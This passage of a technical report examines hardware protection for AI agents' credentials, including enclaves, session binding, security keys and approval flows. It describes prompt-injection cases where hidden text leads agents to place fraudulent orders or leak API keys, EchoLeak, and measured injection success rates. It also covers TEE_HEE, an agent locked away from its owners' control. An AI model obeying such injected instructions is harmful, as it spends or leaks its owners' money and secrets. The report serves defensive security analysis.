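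A separate bug treated unreadable keys as missing, with the same result. Report URI now stores keys separately and refuses the session if it can't read one. An agent platform with a similar fallback would also have to distinguish an agent that never registered a key from one whose key record is damaged.

Many people who logged in through their company's identity provider also got no protection at first. Chrome withheld the session cookie from the registration request because the login had come from another site, so Report URI rejected the request, and Chrome didn't try again. Report URI now waits until the user opens the next page before it offers to bind the session.

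Other faults logged out legitimate users. During that 1.2-second renewal, the browser sent another request with the old cookie, the only one it had, and Report URI treated the cookie as stolen. The developers had barely seen this in testing, where renewals took a few milliseconds. The site now accepts the old cookie until its original expiry time. It also used to end sessions when two renewals used the same challenge, even if both had valid signatures from the right key, but now it replies with a new challenge. Agents would probably trigger such faults more often than people, because they tend to send many requests at once.

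### Acting through the logged-in browser

DBSC's designers never expected it to stop malware that stays on the computer. SpecterOps, a company that simulates attacks to test its clients' defences, has shown that such malware doesn't need to request signatures itself. *Return of the Cookie Monster* (Gomez, 2026), which builds on a talk by Cedric Van Bockhaven, describes how malware on a Windows computer can take control of a running Chrome or Edge browser. The malware can then visit sites as the user and read the pages. The browser renews its cookies as usual, so the sites receive properly authenticated requests from the right device.

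DBSC still prevents the attacker from selling the cookies for use next week. Google's main aim was to force attackers to act on the victim's device, where security software has a better chance of catching them. Gomez suggests that defenders watch for programs that tamper with the browser, which helps a company with a security team more than someone at home.

Gomez remarks that the attacker borrows the browser "the same way your friendly AI agent would", and an agent that drives the user's own browser does have the same access. If a malicious page gets the agent to forward the user's email, the request goes out with a valid cookie, which the browser renews if necessary. WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, is built around a person taking part, but DBSC renews cookies silently by design, so a renewed cookie is no evidence that a person is present.

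DBSC would help if the malicious page got the agent to copy the browser's cookies and send them to an attacker, because the cookies would soon expire. It wouldn't protect anything else the agent could find in the browser, such as private messages or an API key on a settings page.

DBSC also limits how users can share their sessions with an agent. If someone copies cookies from a laptop to a browser in the cloud, a bound session will work there for only a few minutes, so the cloud browser has to log in separately. Many cloud machines run Linux, where Chrome doesn't yet offer DBSC, so the new session would have an ordinary cookie that a thief could use for much longer. A company that required bound sessions would block that session.

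For an agent on the user's computer, a separate browser profile is safer than the user's normal one. The user can sign that profile in to only the sites the agent needs, preferably with accounts that have limited permissions. Each login creates its own session and key, so the user can end the agent's access without logging out everywhere else. DBSC doesn't protect a coding agent in the terminal, because it covers only browser cookies. That agent's OAuth tokens would need a separate mechanism such as DPoP.

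## Enclaves for cloud agents: releasing keys only to approved code

None of the chips described so far can protect an API key while an agent is using it, because the key has to be in a program's memory. An enclave can isolate that memory, and the key's owner can set a key service to release the key only to an enclave running code the owner has approved.

### How the key service checks the code

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a way to release keys only to approved code, through Nitro Enclaves and its Key Management Service (KMS). AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts* defines a Nitro enclave as a virtual machine with its own kernel, memory and processors, split off from a larger virtual machine called the parent. The enclave has no outside network connection and no permanent storage, and even the parent's administrator can't read its memory. The parent carries all the enclave's traffic, so the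 enclave must encrypt anything the parent shouldn't see.

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent in an enclave, and the agent needs an API key for a supplier's ordering service. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* and its companion pages describe the steps.

1. The company builds the enclave's image, a file containing the operating system and the agent. The build tool prints hashes of the whole image, the kernel and the application.
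2. An administrator creates a key in KMS and uses it to generate a data key. The administrator encrypts the API key with the data key, then stores the result with an encrypted copy of the data key.
3. The administrator writes a policy for the KMS key that allows decryption only if the request proves that it comes from an enclave with the expected hashes.
4. When the enclave starts, the program inside asks the Nitro hypervisor for an attestation document. This is a signed statement containing the enclave's measurements and a public key whose private half stays in the enclave.
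5. The program sends the document and the encrypted data key to KMS.
6. KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with the policy. If they differ, or the document is missing, it refuses.
7. KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The parent forwards the reply but can't read it. The enclave decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the API key.

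On Intel and AMD machines, the processor produces the signed statement, and the manufacturer vouches for the signing key. On Nitro, Amazon's hypervisor signs the statement, so the company still has to trust Amazon. A Nitro enclave can protect the API key from malware on the parent and from most of the company's own staff.

The process suits bearer secrets best. AWS lists five KMS operations that can return a result only the enclave can read, including decryption and the creation of key pairs. Signing isn't one of them, so if the company wants only approved code to use a signing key, it would normally have KMS release that key into the enclave's memory, where a flaw in the agent's program could expose it.

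### Policies, updates and revocation

Even a correct policy in step 3 can leave the API key exposed. If an administrator creates a KMS key without writing a policy, Amazon's default gives the company's account full access, including decryption. The account's administrators can then grant themselves permission to decrypt the API key without an enclave. AWS suggests removing decryption from the account's general permissions. Someone who can still edit the policy can restore that permission, so the company can still decrypt the API key if the enclave stops working. Amazon's logs show who does this.

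Updates cause the same difficulty as with a TPM key tied to startup measurements, because every new build of the agent has a new hash. Instead of approving each hash, the company can approve any image signed with its own certificate, which Amazon also measures. AWS recommends also checking the role assigned to the parent machine. Anyone who has the company's signing key can get malicious code approved, so Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) warns against putting an unprotected copy of the key on a cloud machine. The company also needs to renew the certificate, because an enclave won't start from an image whose certificate has expired.

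Trail of Bits also warns that the measurements don't cover the image's metadata section. A service that relied on a version number recorded there could accept an old, vulnerable image that someone had relabelled.

Changing the policy prevents future releases of the key but doesn't remove a key that an enclave already has. To cut off an agent immediately, the company has to stop the enclave or cancel the API key with the supplier. Cancelling the key is safer because it also blocks anyone who has copied the key.

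### A deceived agent inside an enclave

Suppose the purchasing agent reads a supplier's catalogue containing hidden instructions to order 500 extra units and ship them to another address. The agent's code hasn't changed, so its measurements still match the policy. The agent uses the real API key to place the order while the enclave continues to protect its memory.

If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, the hidden text could also contain an instruction to send the API key to an attacker's website. The enclave may make this theft harder to notice, because the agent encrypts the request before it reaches the parent. The company's monitoring software would show the destination but not the contents. The parent could block unfamiliar destinations, though the agent might still leak the key through a site it is supposed to use.

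Forough and colleagues cite a similar attack from 2025, EchoLeak, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. An enclave would not have stopped it, because the attacker never needed to read or alter Copilot's memory.

A company can instead put only a small signing program in the enclave and run the agent outside.

| Attack | Whole agent in the enclave | Only the signer in the enclave |
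|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator reads the machine's memory | Reveals neither the key nor the agent's data | Reveals the agent's data but not the key |
| The cloud operator alters the agent | Attestation reveals a changed image | The altered agent can request signatures |
| A malicious email tells the agent to reveal the key | Works if the agent's tools can read the key | Fails, because the agent doesn't have the key |
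| A malicious email tells the agent to use the key | Works unless something checks the request | Works unless the signer checks the request |
| The agent's software includes a malicious package | The package may be able to copy the key | The package can only request signatures |

For an API key, the small program would be a broker that makes the request itself, because the supplier cannot use a signature.

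If the aim is to protect a credential, the small program is the better choice. Reviewers can read all its code, and it rarely needs updating, so its approved hash can stay the same for months. It can also apply rules that the agent can't change, such as a spending limit. Putting the whole agent in an enclave makes more sense when the agent's documents and conversations are confidential too. A company with both needs can run the agent in an enclave and keep its credentials in a separate protected area.

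### Omega: checking tool calls inside the enclave

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that encloses whole agents but keeps the checks on their behaviour where the agents cannot access them. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, and the language model runs on a protected NVIDIA H100.

The design uses privilege levels that AMD's processors enforce inside the virtual machine. A small monitor at the highest level controls which memory the other levels can use. Software at the next level starts agents and checks their requests. The agents and the model are at the lowest level, in separate memory areas. An agent has no direct network access, so it must send a request to the level above to reach a tool or another agent.

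That level compares each request with a policy. A policy can restrict which servers and tools an agent may use, what values it may pass to them and how many times it may call them, and can require the user's permission. A shopping agent's policy might allow one approved shop, limit the agent to one purchase and require confirmation before any bank transfer. The agent can't read or alter the policy.

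Bodea and colleagues tested the policies on five kinds of attack, using gpt-oss-120b and simulated tools. In one attack, the user asked to see some API keys, and the attacker injected an instruction for the agent to email the file containing them to a stranger.

| Attack | Success without the policy | Success with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Send private data to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeat a purchase | 90% | 0% |
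| Read a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Use a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% |
| Change the amount of a bank transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

The zeros show that the checking software enforces a suitable policy, but Bodea and colleagues wrote each policy with the attack in mind. An owner has to anticipate attacks, and a list of approved sites can easily be too broad. The Nx thieves posted stolen credentials on their victims' GitHub accounts, so a rule that allowed all of GitHub would not have stopped them. The last result also depended on the user noticing that the injected text had added $1,000 to a $125 transfer.

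Blocking an attack also didn't guarantee that the agent finished its work. Without hostile text, gpt-oss-120b made the correct tool call for 99% of requests. Hostile text lowered that to 71% without the policy and 81% with it. A small DeepSeek model made the correct call for only 27% of requests containing hostile text, even with the policy, so an attacker could still prevent that agent from handling most requests correctly.

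Each check takes about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a typical request to the model. Omega starts an agent in about a tenth of a second, whereas starting each agent in its own confidential virtual machine takes about 18 seconds. The first attestation takes 8.3 seconds for the platform and 15.6 for the model, but later requests can reuse most of it.

Omega was slower than systems without confidential computing in web-browsing tests by Bodea and colleagues, although they say it matches the performance of such systems. Each step took 36% longer on average than with agents in ordinary containers, and 7% longer than with agents in ordinary virtual machines. Omega was 5–20% faster than running each agent in its own confidential virtual machine. Many companies would accept the added delay for sensitive work.

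A more serious limitation is that the tested prototype lacked both the startup measurements and the privilege levels that are supposed to keep agents away from the checking software. Bodea and colleagues estimated from how long it takes to switch levels that the missing isolation would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That estimate is plausible, but nobody has tested whether a hostile agent could break out of the finished system.

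Omega's middle level could also act as a credential broker. It already checks every outgoing request against the policy, so it could add the API key to the ones it approves, much as NVIDIA's gateway does for NemoClaw.

### Phones, and what nobody has built yet

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation for phones and other personal devices. It uses a new feature of Arm processors to run the agent, the language model and each connected application in separate confidential virtual machines. The owner of each part checks that part's attestation before sending it any secrets. A travel company's booking application could therefore hold an API key that neither the agent nor the phone's operating system could read.

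No company yet sells a device with this Arm feature. Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on a small development board and found that the isolation added less than 5.15% to response times. The board was slow. A chatbot using a small Llama model took 278 seconds to answer without the isolation and 290 seconds with it, and nearly all of that time was spent generating text. On a phone that answers in two seconds, a fixed communication delay could be a much larger share of the total. The measurements covered only the agent and the model, not the overhead of calling a separate application that holds a key.

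The design assumes that users trust their own phones. The app that takes the user's instructions runs in the phone's ordinary operating system, so malware there couldn't read the booking key but could ask the agent to book something. Abdollahi and colleagues say that malicious users may control some devices, but they exclude physical attacks. This leaves a gap, because a malicious user would have physical access to the phone for as long as they liked.

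Forough and colleagues found no established system that protects an agent from end to end. One problem is attestation when agents delegate work. If a travel-booking agent asks a second agent to pay for a hotel, and that agent uses a third, the hotel needs evidence about all three machines and the instructions passed between them. Omega can attest to the parts it measures on its own platform, but a general method for chains across several companies is still an open problem, as is building attestation into the protocols agents use to communicate.

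The survey also lists unsolved problems with protecting agents' long-term memory, the speed of large models on protected GPUs, information leaks while a model generates text, and the evidence that European regulators will require. It cites a 2025 poll by the market researcher IDC in which 75% of organisations said they were adopting confidential computing, but only 18% were using it in production. The poll covered much more than agents.

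### TEE_HEE: locking out the owner

In October 2024, members of Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots' Teleport team gave an agent called TEE_HEE an X account and an Ethereum wallet. Companies usually use enclaves to protect credentials from outsiders, but this group used one to keep the agent's credentials from its own members, because it wanted to prove that no person could post as the agent. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the launch to 29 October.

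The wallet was simple because the program could generate the private key inside the enclave and never release it. The X account, however, already had a human owner who knew the password. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how the enclave took over the account.

1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one generated inside the enclave.
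2. The program logged in to X, changed that password too and linked the account to the email address it now controlled.
3. It removed the phone number and connected apps, and logged out every existing session.
4. It obtained an OAuth token, which it used to post every 30 minutes.

Just after the password reset, the processor signed an attestation containing a hash of the virtual machine and the name of the X account. Anyone could build the published code and compare its hash with the one in the attestation to check that the approved program had taken over that account.

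The proof covered less than the developers claimed. TEE_HEE's language model ran outside the enclave, through a service called OpenRouter, which Nous Research openly trusted to run the model faithfully. Anyone able to alter the model's replies could have controlled what the agent said without knowing a password. X and the email provider could presumably also reset or suspend the accounts they hosted, whereas no company could override the agent's control of its wallet.

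The developers planned for recovery by having the program print the account credentials in a log seven days after launch, so a person could take over the account or move it to another agent. Before then, they could stop the program only by switching off the machine. That would have ended the posting, but might also have destroyed the only copy of the passwords if the program kept them in memory. Nous Research says the timed release covers the account credentials and the wallet key never leaves the enclave. Taken literally, that means any money in the wallet would be lost if the machine failed.

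The seven-day release also limits how long the proof is useful. The attestation records that the program took control on a certain day, and its signature remains valid after people have the password again. A reader who checked the attestation a month later could not tell from it who wrote a post published on the day of the check.

Locking out the owner makes sense for an experiment about autonomy, but seven days is too long to wait if an agent starts sending abuse or spending money. For most agents, the owner should be able to stop the agent but not impersonate it. A company can arrange this by keeping an administrator account at the service, with permission to suspend the agent's account but not to act through it. The company should test the suspension before the agent starts work.

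### Attacks on the memory of enclaves

Researchers have since shown that someone with physical access to a machine like TEE_HEE's could bypass its protection. In 2025, two groups published attacks on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, called Battering RAM and WireTap. Both used an interposer, a device placed on the connection between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail, from the same group as WireTap, then extended WireTap's method to newer servers.

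The WireTap attack became public on 30 September 2025. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, it took less than $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes to obtain a key that could sign false attestations. Intel's software accepted these attestations. The researchers used one to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on enclaves to keep its data private, and received a secret on which the network's protection depends.

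TEE.fail works on servers with DDR5 memory, including Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's recent EPYC processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the interposer in *TEE.fail* for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier estimates for such equipment were about $170,000. The attacker also needs to modify the server's operating system, which the machine's operator can do.

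The attack exploits a trade-off manufacturers made so that servers could encrypt far more memory. Intel's older protection for personal computers added randomness to the encryption but handled only 512 MB. The server version handles up to 1 TB but omits that randomness, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text.

To sign something, a program typically works through a secret number in small pieces, using each piece to look up an entry in a table. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each entry, then recovered the secret number piece by piece by watching which entries the program used. They extracted one of Intel's attestation keys by observing a single signature.

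An attacker with that key can sign a statement that any program is running in a genuine, fully updated Intel enclave. A key service that relied on Intel's signature alone would send an agent's credentials to an ordinary computer. Chuang and colleagues also defeated the protection of applications using dstack, the framework TEE_HEE had run on. They passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer while running the work unprotected.

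On AMD's processors, researchers extracted signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library running in a confidential virtual machine, despite a new AMD feature meant to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor. An agent's signing key would be exposed to the same attack, which doesn't require forging an attestation.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem in existing processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption with an update.

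This position is reasonable for a server in a large cloud provider's building, where an attacker would need to reach the right rack, install the device and control the machine's software. It is much less reasonable for blockchain networks that let strangers contribute servers, because the person the enclave is supposed to keep out owns the machine and can open it at home.

Two of the affected projects played down the danger. Flashbots said the attacks didn't compromise any production systems. That can be true even though Chuang and colleagues had shown that a malicious operator of BuilderNet, a Flashbots-backed system for assembling Ethereum blocks, could extract secrets and profit from other people's trades. Secret Labs, which develops Secret, said that neither data nor funds were at risk. This is harder to accept, since all of Secret's validators shared one master key and Chuang and colleagues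 had extracted a key that gave access to it.

Enclaves also have flaws that attackers can exploit without touching the machine. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines, and a flaw disclosed in February 2025 that let attackers load malicious microcode, a processor's low-level instructions, onto AMD processors. Manufacturers can often repair such flaws with updates, and a key service can withhold keys from machines that haven't installed them. That check doesn't stop TEE.fail, which broke Intel machines that were fully up to date.

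Since the disclosure, several projects have begun checking where a server is before giving it secrets. Flashbots is working on proof that machines are in approved data centres. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which users accept only particular processors they know to be in secure places. Either measure would stop someone from using a forged attestation from a server at home, but the key's owner would still have to trust the data centre's staff not to open the machine. In case they do, the owner can give each enclave a separate credential with narrow permissions and an expiry date, so that one opened server doesn't expose every agent's accounts.

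## Secure elements in USB keys and hardware wallets

A USB security key or hardware wallet can stay on its owner's desk, whereas an enclave's owner has to trust the staff of the building where the server runs. An agent can retrieve credentials from the device whenever it needs them, or a person can use the device to approve what the agent proposes. The first arrangement lets the agent work unattended, but it may give the agent the secrets the chip is meant to protect. The second keeps the key away from the agent, but it works only if the person can tell what each request will do.

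### A vault that returns the secret

The Agent Vault Protocol (AVP) is a draft open standard for giving agents their credentials. An agent uses the same commands whether its secrets are in an encrypted file, the operating system's keychain, a remote vault or a secure element. For the secure element, the project planned a USB key called NexusClaw, which it advertises as the first designed specifically for AI agents.

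*Secure Credentials for AI Agents*, the home page of the Agent Vault Protocol project, says that with hardware storage "Keys never leave the chip". But its sample program connects to the USB device, enters a PIN, fetches an Anthropic API key and passes it to LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, so the key has left the chip before the agent makes its first request.

| Operation | What the agent receives |
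|---|---|
| DISCOVER, LIST | The vault's capabilities, or the names of its secrets |
| AUTHENTICATE | A session, which lasts an hour by default |
| STORE, ROTATE, DELETE | Confirmation of the change |
| RETRIEVE | The secret itself |
| HW_SIGN (hardware only) | A signature |
| HW_CHALLENGE, HW_ATTEST (hardware only) | Evidence about the device or a stored secret |

Agent Vault Protocol's *Core Concepts* defines RETRIEVE as getting a secret's value. The standard's lowest level requires only STORE and RETRIEVE, so a vault that never releases secrets could not conform. HW_SIGN keeps the key inside the device, but it can't help with an API key. The developers list only P-256 signatures, the same restriction as on Apple's Secure Enclave.

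Hardware storage doesn't protect a retrieved API key against a full takeover of the computer or a copy of its memory, although the project claims it protects against both, along with the other five threats on its list. Malware can read the key from memory after the agent fetches it. Malware may also be able to fetch the key directly, because an agent that works unattended needs the PIN somewhere on the computer. The session's time limit doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen API key, since the key keeps working after the session ends.

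NexusClaw would still stop an infostealer that only copies files, and a thief who took the device would need its PIN and be locked out after too many wrong guesses. This protection is roughly equivalent to sealing with a TPM, but the owner can unplug the device.

AVP can also make secrets easier to steal. It offers each of its seven basic operations as an MCP tool, so the language model could call RETRIEVE and receive the API key in its context. A malicious web page could then get the agent to disclose the key. The signing tools in the Huawei experiment avoided this risk. AVP's Python package, *avp-py*, also includes a function that copies secrets into environment variables, which the project elsewhere describes as insecure.

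If the hardware is unavailable, AVP automatically falls back to the keychain and then to an encrypted file, with no indication to the agent of which store is in use. The agent can continue without the USB key only if a copy of the secret exists in a weaker store, where malware could find it. An owner who wants hardware protection should turn the fallback off, so that the agent stops when the hardware is unavailable.

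The project's plans for attestation have a similar flaw. In Agent Vault Protocol's *avp-hardware*, a sample certificate is supposed to prove that an Anthropic API key is in certified hardware and "has never been exported". But Anthropic creates the key outside that hardware, and each RETRIEVE exports it again. Moving the key to NexusClaw adds another copy, because the project's *Migration Guide* tells users to export their keychain secrets to a temporary file and import that file into the device. The numbered steps don't include securely deleting the file, although the guide includes that step when users move secrets from a file to a keychain.

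### NexusClaw's missing release

NexusClaw appears not to have shipped. In June, the project's home page still listed it as "Coming March 2026". The separate repository for AVP hardware has no releases. It describes a reference device that is still in development and uses the ATECC608B chip, whereas the developers say NexusClaw will use the TROPIC01 chip.

Other details conflict too. The home page advertises 128 storage slots, but the migration guide gives a typical range of 32 to 64. Agent Vault Protocol's *Security Model* describes NexusClaw as certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a US government standard for cryptographic devices, but the hardware repository lists that certification as "in progress". The AVP standard is at version 0.1.0, and its developers are still looking for an independent security audit. The hardware option is not a good reason to choose AVP today.

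### Encrypting an agent's tokens with a Ledger

Ledger, a French maker of hardware wallets, sells devices that can protect API tokens on disk. Ledger's *OpenPGP encryption* describes an app that keeps a private decryption key in the device. The user encrypts a token with the matching public key, and a program can decrypt the token only while the device is connected. In a stricter mode, the user must also tap the device for each decryption.

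For most agent secrets, however, Ledger recommends a different product, the Ledger Key Ring, which needs the device only during setup. Afterwards the computer can decrypt secrets without the device. This is convenient for an agent that works overnight, but malware that gains the same access to the Key Ring may also be able to decrypt the secrets.

Ledger says that no process on the machine can read the secrets once the device is unplugged. That is true of files encrypted with the OpenPGP app, but not of a token that the agent has already decrypted. The tap is useful for a token that the agent needs once a day, because an unexpected request would stand out. If the agent needs the token every few minutes, the user can't easily distinguish its requests from those of malware.

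### What a button press proves

Security keys use a touch to check that someone is at the device (user presence), which a remote attacker normally can't fake. A PIN or fingerprint adds evidence that it is the right person (user verification). Neither check shows that the person knew what the device was about to sign.

To check what they are approving, a person needs a trusted display, meaning a screen that the computer's software can't alter. A YubiKey, the USB security key made by Yubico, has no screen, so its user reads the request on a computer or phone. Ledger's hardware wallets, which the company calls signers, have their own screens. In Ledger's *Don’t Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), Ian Rogers, the company's Chief Human Agency Officer, argues that a laptop or smartphone can't securely approve an important transaction because malware may be running on it. The argument is technically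 sound, although Rogers has a commercial interest in making it because Ledger sells devices with screens.

Logging in with a security key gives a person much weaker control over an agent than approving each action. Ledger's *Security Key* explains that an agent can use a session that a person has opened but can't open a new one. Ledger presents this as a simple way to keep a person involved, but someone who logs in to GitHub in the morning hasn't approved what the agent does there later in the day.

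### Yubico's signed approvals

In March 2026, Yubico (2026) announced an approval system with Delinea, a company that manages access to business systems. When an agent reaches a risky step, such as releasing software to customers, Delinea's platform pauses the work. A person then uses a YubiKey to sign a Role Delegation Token, which states the agent's permissions and limits, and the platform lets the agent continue. Yubico planned to give customers early access from the second quarter.

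The hardware approval and the platform depend on each other. Albert Biketi, Yubico's product and technology chief, calls a hardware approval without such a platform "a signature with no enforcement point". The platform also has to control the only route to the action, because an agent that holds another credential that can release the software can skip the approval.

Yubico, IBM and the login company Auth0 propose a similar arrangement, with Auth0 sending the request to the person who decides through a separate channel. In an example from Wordtext's *Securing agentic AI*, the person sees "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" and taps a YubiKey. The separate channel helps if an attacker controls only the agent's computer. The bank or payment system still has to check that the transfer it receives matches the description the person approved.

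Yubico's *AI is Hunting your Users* claims that nobody can replay or remotely manipulate these approvals. A valid signature does prevent later changes to the signed text. But malware on the approver's computer could show one request and send the YubiKey another, and the approver would have no second screen to check.

The same brochure also recommends the YubiKey's smart-card function for agents because it can authenticate them without human intervention. This is a sensible way to give an agent a non-exportable key on a machine with no TPM. But a YubiKey signature alone doesn't prove that a person was involved, so the relying party has to know which key signed and whether that key requires a touch.

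Yubico added preview support in YubiKey 5.8 for signing documents and approvals through a WebAuthn extension. This could spare developers from building their own signing systems, but browsers and services must also support the extension.

### Ledger's approval queue

Ledger set out its plans in April in *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026) and released the first tools in June after a private trial with more than 1,000 agents. The Ledger Wallet command-line tool lets an agent check balances and prepare payments on a computer to which the user has connected a signer. Agent Intent is for agents running elsewhere. The agent queues a proposed transaction, and the owner later reviews it on the signer's screen and approves or rejects it.

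SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) reports that this design prevents anyone from moving funds even if attackers compromise the agent's software. Ledger (2026) claims, more carefully, that a compromised agent can ask for a signature but can't make the device sign without its owner. That is right as long as the device works properly, and it rules out the Huawei result in which agents acting on their own got the wrong file signed. However, the owner can still approve the wrong transaction.

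### Approval and autonomy

Ledger suggests telling an agent to buy ether, Ethereum's currency, if the price falls 10% in a day. If that happens at three in the morning, the agent can prepare the purchase within seconds, but it won't go through until the owner wakes up and presses a button, and by then the price may have recovered. A delay of a few hours hardly matters for another of Ledger's examples, a weekly purchase of $200 in bitcoin.

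People also become less careful about approvals when they have to give them often. Darinor's *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (2026) argues that if a prompt appears fifty times a day, a user who reads it carefully on Monday will approve it by reflex by Wednesday. Darinor, a small security firm, offers no measurements, but the prediction is plausible. If one request in 500 were malicious, a person who handles fifty each working day would see a malicious one about every two weeks, after hundreds of legitimate ones.

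The problem grows with the number of agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands and notes that human approval isn't always the right control. Yubico's proposal with Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, would also let agents act alone in most cases and require a person only when the stakes are high.

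Someone other than the agent then has to decide which actions are high-stakes. Ledger addresses this with Agent Policies, which are rules that an HSM enforces. An owner might allow an agent to spend $500 a day or to use three particular smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. The HSM would sign any transaction within the rules and send the rest to the owner.

A spending limit alone would let a deceived agent send an attacker $500 a day, or $15,000 in a month. Limiting the recipients as well would prevent most of that loss. The owner would also be relying on the HSM rather than the device on the desk, because the HSM signs while the owner is asleep.

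Ledger planned Agent Policies for the third quarter of 2026, but they don't appear in its overview of agent tools. According to that overview, every transaction needs physical confirmation, so Ledger's current consumer tools are safe mainly because an agent can't complete a transaction on its own. Ledger's enterprise product already enforces rules in an HSM, such as requiring three of five people to sign, including the finance chief.

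### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit without extracting a private key. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program moved funds only after several people had signed with their own devices. These signers prepared transactions on a website run by the company Safe.

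The attackers first compromised a Safe developer's laptop. They took session tokens for Safe's Amazon cloud account, which let them in without repeating the multi-factor login. Then they added code to Safe's website that altered transactions only for certain wallets, including Bybit's. On 21 February, Bybit's staff began what looked like a routine transfer.

| | What the website showed | What the devices signed |
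|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A contract belonging to the attackers |
| Action | Send ether | Run the attackers' code with the wallet's own authority |
| Effect | Top up the wallet for daily use | Replace the program controlling the wallet |

Three people approved the transaction. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last, using a Ledger, and later said the device had not shown the transaction in a readable form. Once the attackers' program controlled the wallet, they emptied it without any more signatures.

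The hardware worked as designed, keeping the keys inside and signing only after people approved. Extra signers added little protection because they all relied on the same website. A YubiKey's web address check would not have helped either, because the altered code came from Safe's real site.

Approving data that the device can't translate is called blind signing. Ledger introduced a remedy, Clear Signing, in 2023, two years before the theft. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* explains that a smart contract's developers describe each function in a standard format and publish the description in an open registry. The wallet software fetches the description, and the signer uses it to show the action, recipient and amount in plain language. Ledger handed control of the standard to the Ethereum Foundation in May 2026.

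Clear Signing might have stopped the Bybit theft if the devices had shown the destination and a warning that the transaction would run code from another contract. The function name alone would not have been enough, because the attackers had called their function "transfer". Ledger also warns that a malicious contract can publish a misleading description of its functions.

Coverage is still incomplete. A contract needs a description in the registry, and if the transaction comes from another company's wallet software, that company needs an agreement with Ledger. Otherwise, the user may have to sign blindly. People who regularly approve unreadable transactions will probably approve a malicious one too, so a company should refuse to sign any transaction that its devices can't display in readable form.

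It could also add a rule to the wallet's own program that rejects outside code unless it comes from an approved contract. Such a rule would have blocked the Bybit transaction whatever the signers believed, and it works just as well when an agent proposes the transaction. An agent that has read hostile text can describe a theft as a routine payment, as Safe's altered website did. The owner therefore has to judge the transaction from the device's screen, not the agent's summary.

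### Flaws in the chips

Secure elements are hard to attack, but researchers have extracted keys from several widely used ones. Ledger's technology chief, Charles Guillemet, runs the company's laboratory for this work. Bronsdon (2026) interviewed him about AI agents in *You Can't Secure an AI Agent with Software*.

| Flaw | Access the attacker needed | What owners could do |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA, 2017 | The public key | Replace the YubiKey, or update the identity card |
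| EUCLEAK, 2024 | The opened device for a few minutes | Buy a YubiKey with newer firmware |
| Trezor Safe 3, 2025 | The opened device | Buy from a trusted seller, because an update can't repair the chip |

The ROCA flaw in Infineon's RSA keys affected some YubiKey 4 devices and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, as well as TPMs. Estonia remotely updated cards to use a different type of key. Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates on YubiKeys because an attacker might use them to install malicious firmware, so it offered free replacements.

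The EUCLEAK flaw was in Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures. Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab found that the duration of one step varied slightly with a secret number. By measuring a YubiKey 5's electromagnetic emissions while it signed, he could calculate the private key. The equipment cost about €11,000. An attacker had to open the device and, to copy a login key, usually needed the victim's password as well. The flaw had gone undetected through about 80 formal security evaluations over 14 years.

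Yubico replaced Infineon's code in firmware 5.7, released a few months before Roche published the attack, but owners of older keys couldn't install the update. They also have to buy a new key to get the signing feature added in version 5.8.

The Trezor Safe 3, a hardware wallet from one of Ledger's competitors, has a secure element but signs transactions on an ordinary microcontroller. Ledger's laboratory showed in 2025 that an attacker who opened the wallet could change the microcontroller's software by disturbing its power supply. An attacker who did this before the wallet reached its buyer could later steal the key or make the wallet produce unsafe signatures. A secure element doesn't guarantee that a wallet's screen is trustworthy, because another chip may control the display.

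An attacker can't use prompt injection to carry out EUCLEAK or physically open a hardware wallet, so these attacks matter less for most agents than a careless approval. They matter more when an owner leaves a USB key in an unattended office computer, where someone could take it for an evening and return it. The owner can register a spare key in advance and revoke the first if it disappears, even briefly.

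## Passkeys for agents: the Agent Authenticator design

Many phones, laptops and USB security keys hold passkeys, which let people log in to websites without a password. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes something similar for agents. An agent would use its own hardware-held keys for routine work, and its owner would use a passkey to set the agent's limits and approve its riskiest actions, so the owner would not have to touch a device for every request. Ganesan, an independent researcher, published the design in November without building a full version, measuring its performance or formally verifying it.

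### Why an agent can't use an ordinary passkey

When someone creates a passkey for a website, their device generates a key pair for that site and gives the site the public key. At each login, the site sends a fresh challenge and the browser adds the site's address. The device signs both, along with a counter and two flags that record user presence and user verification.

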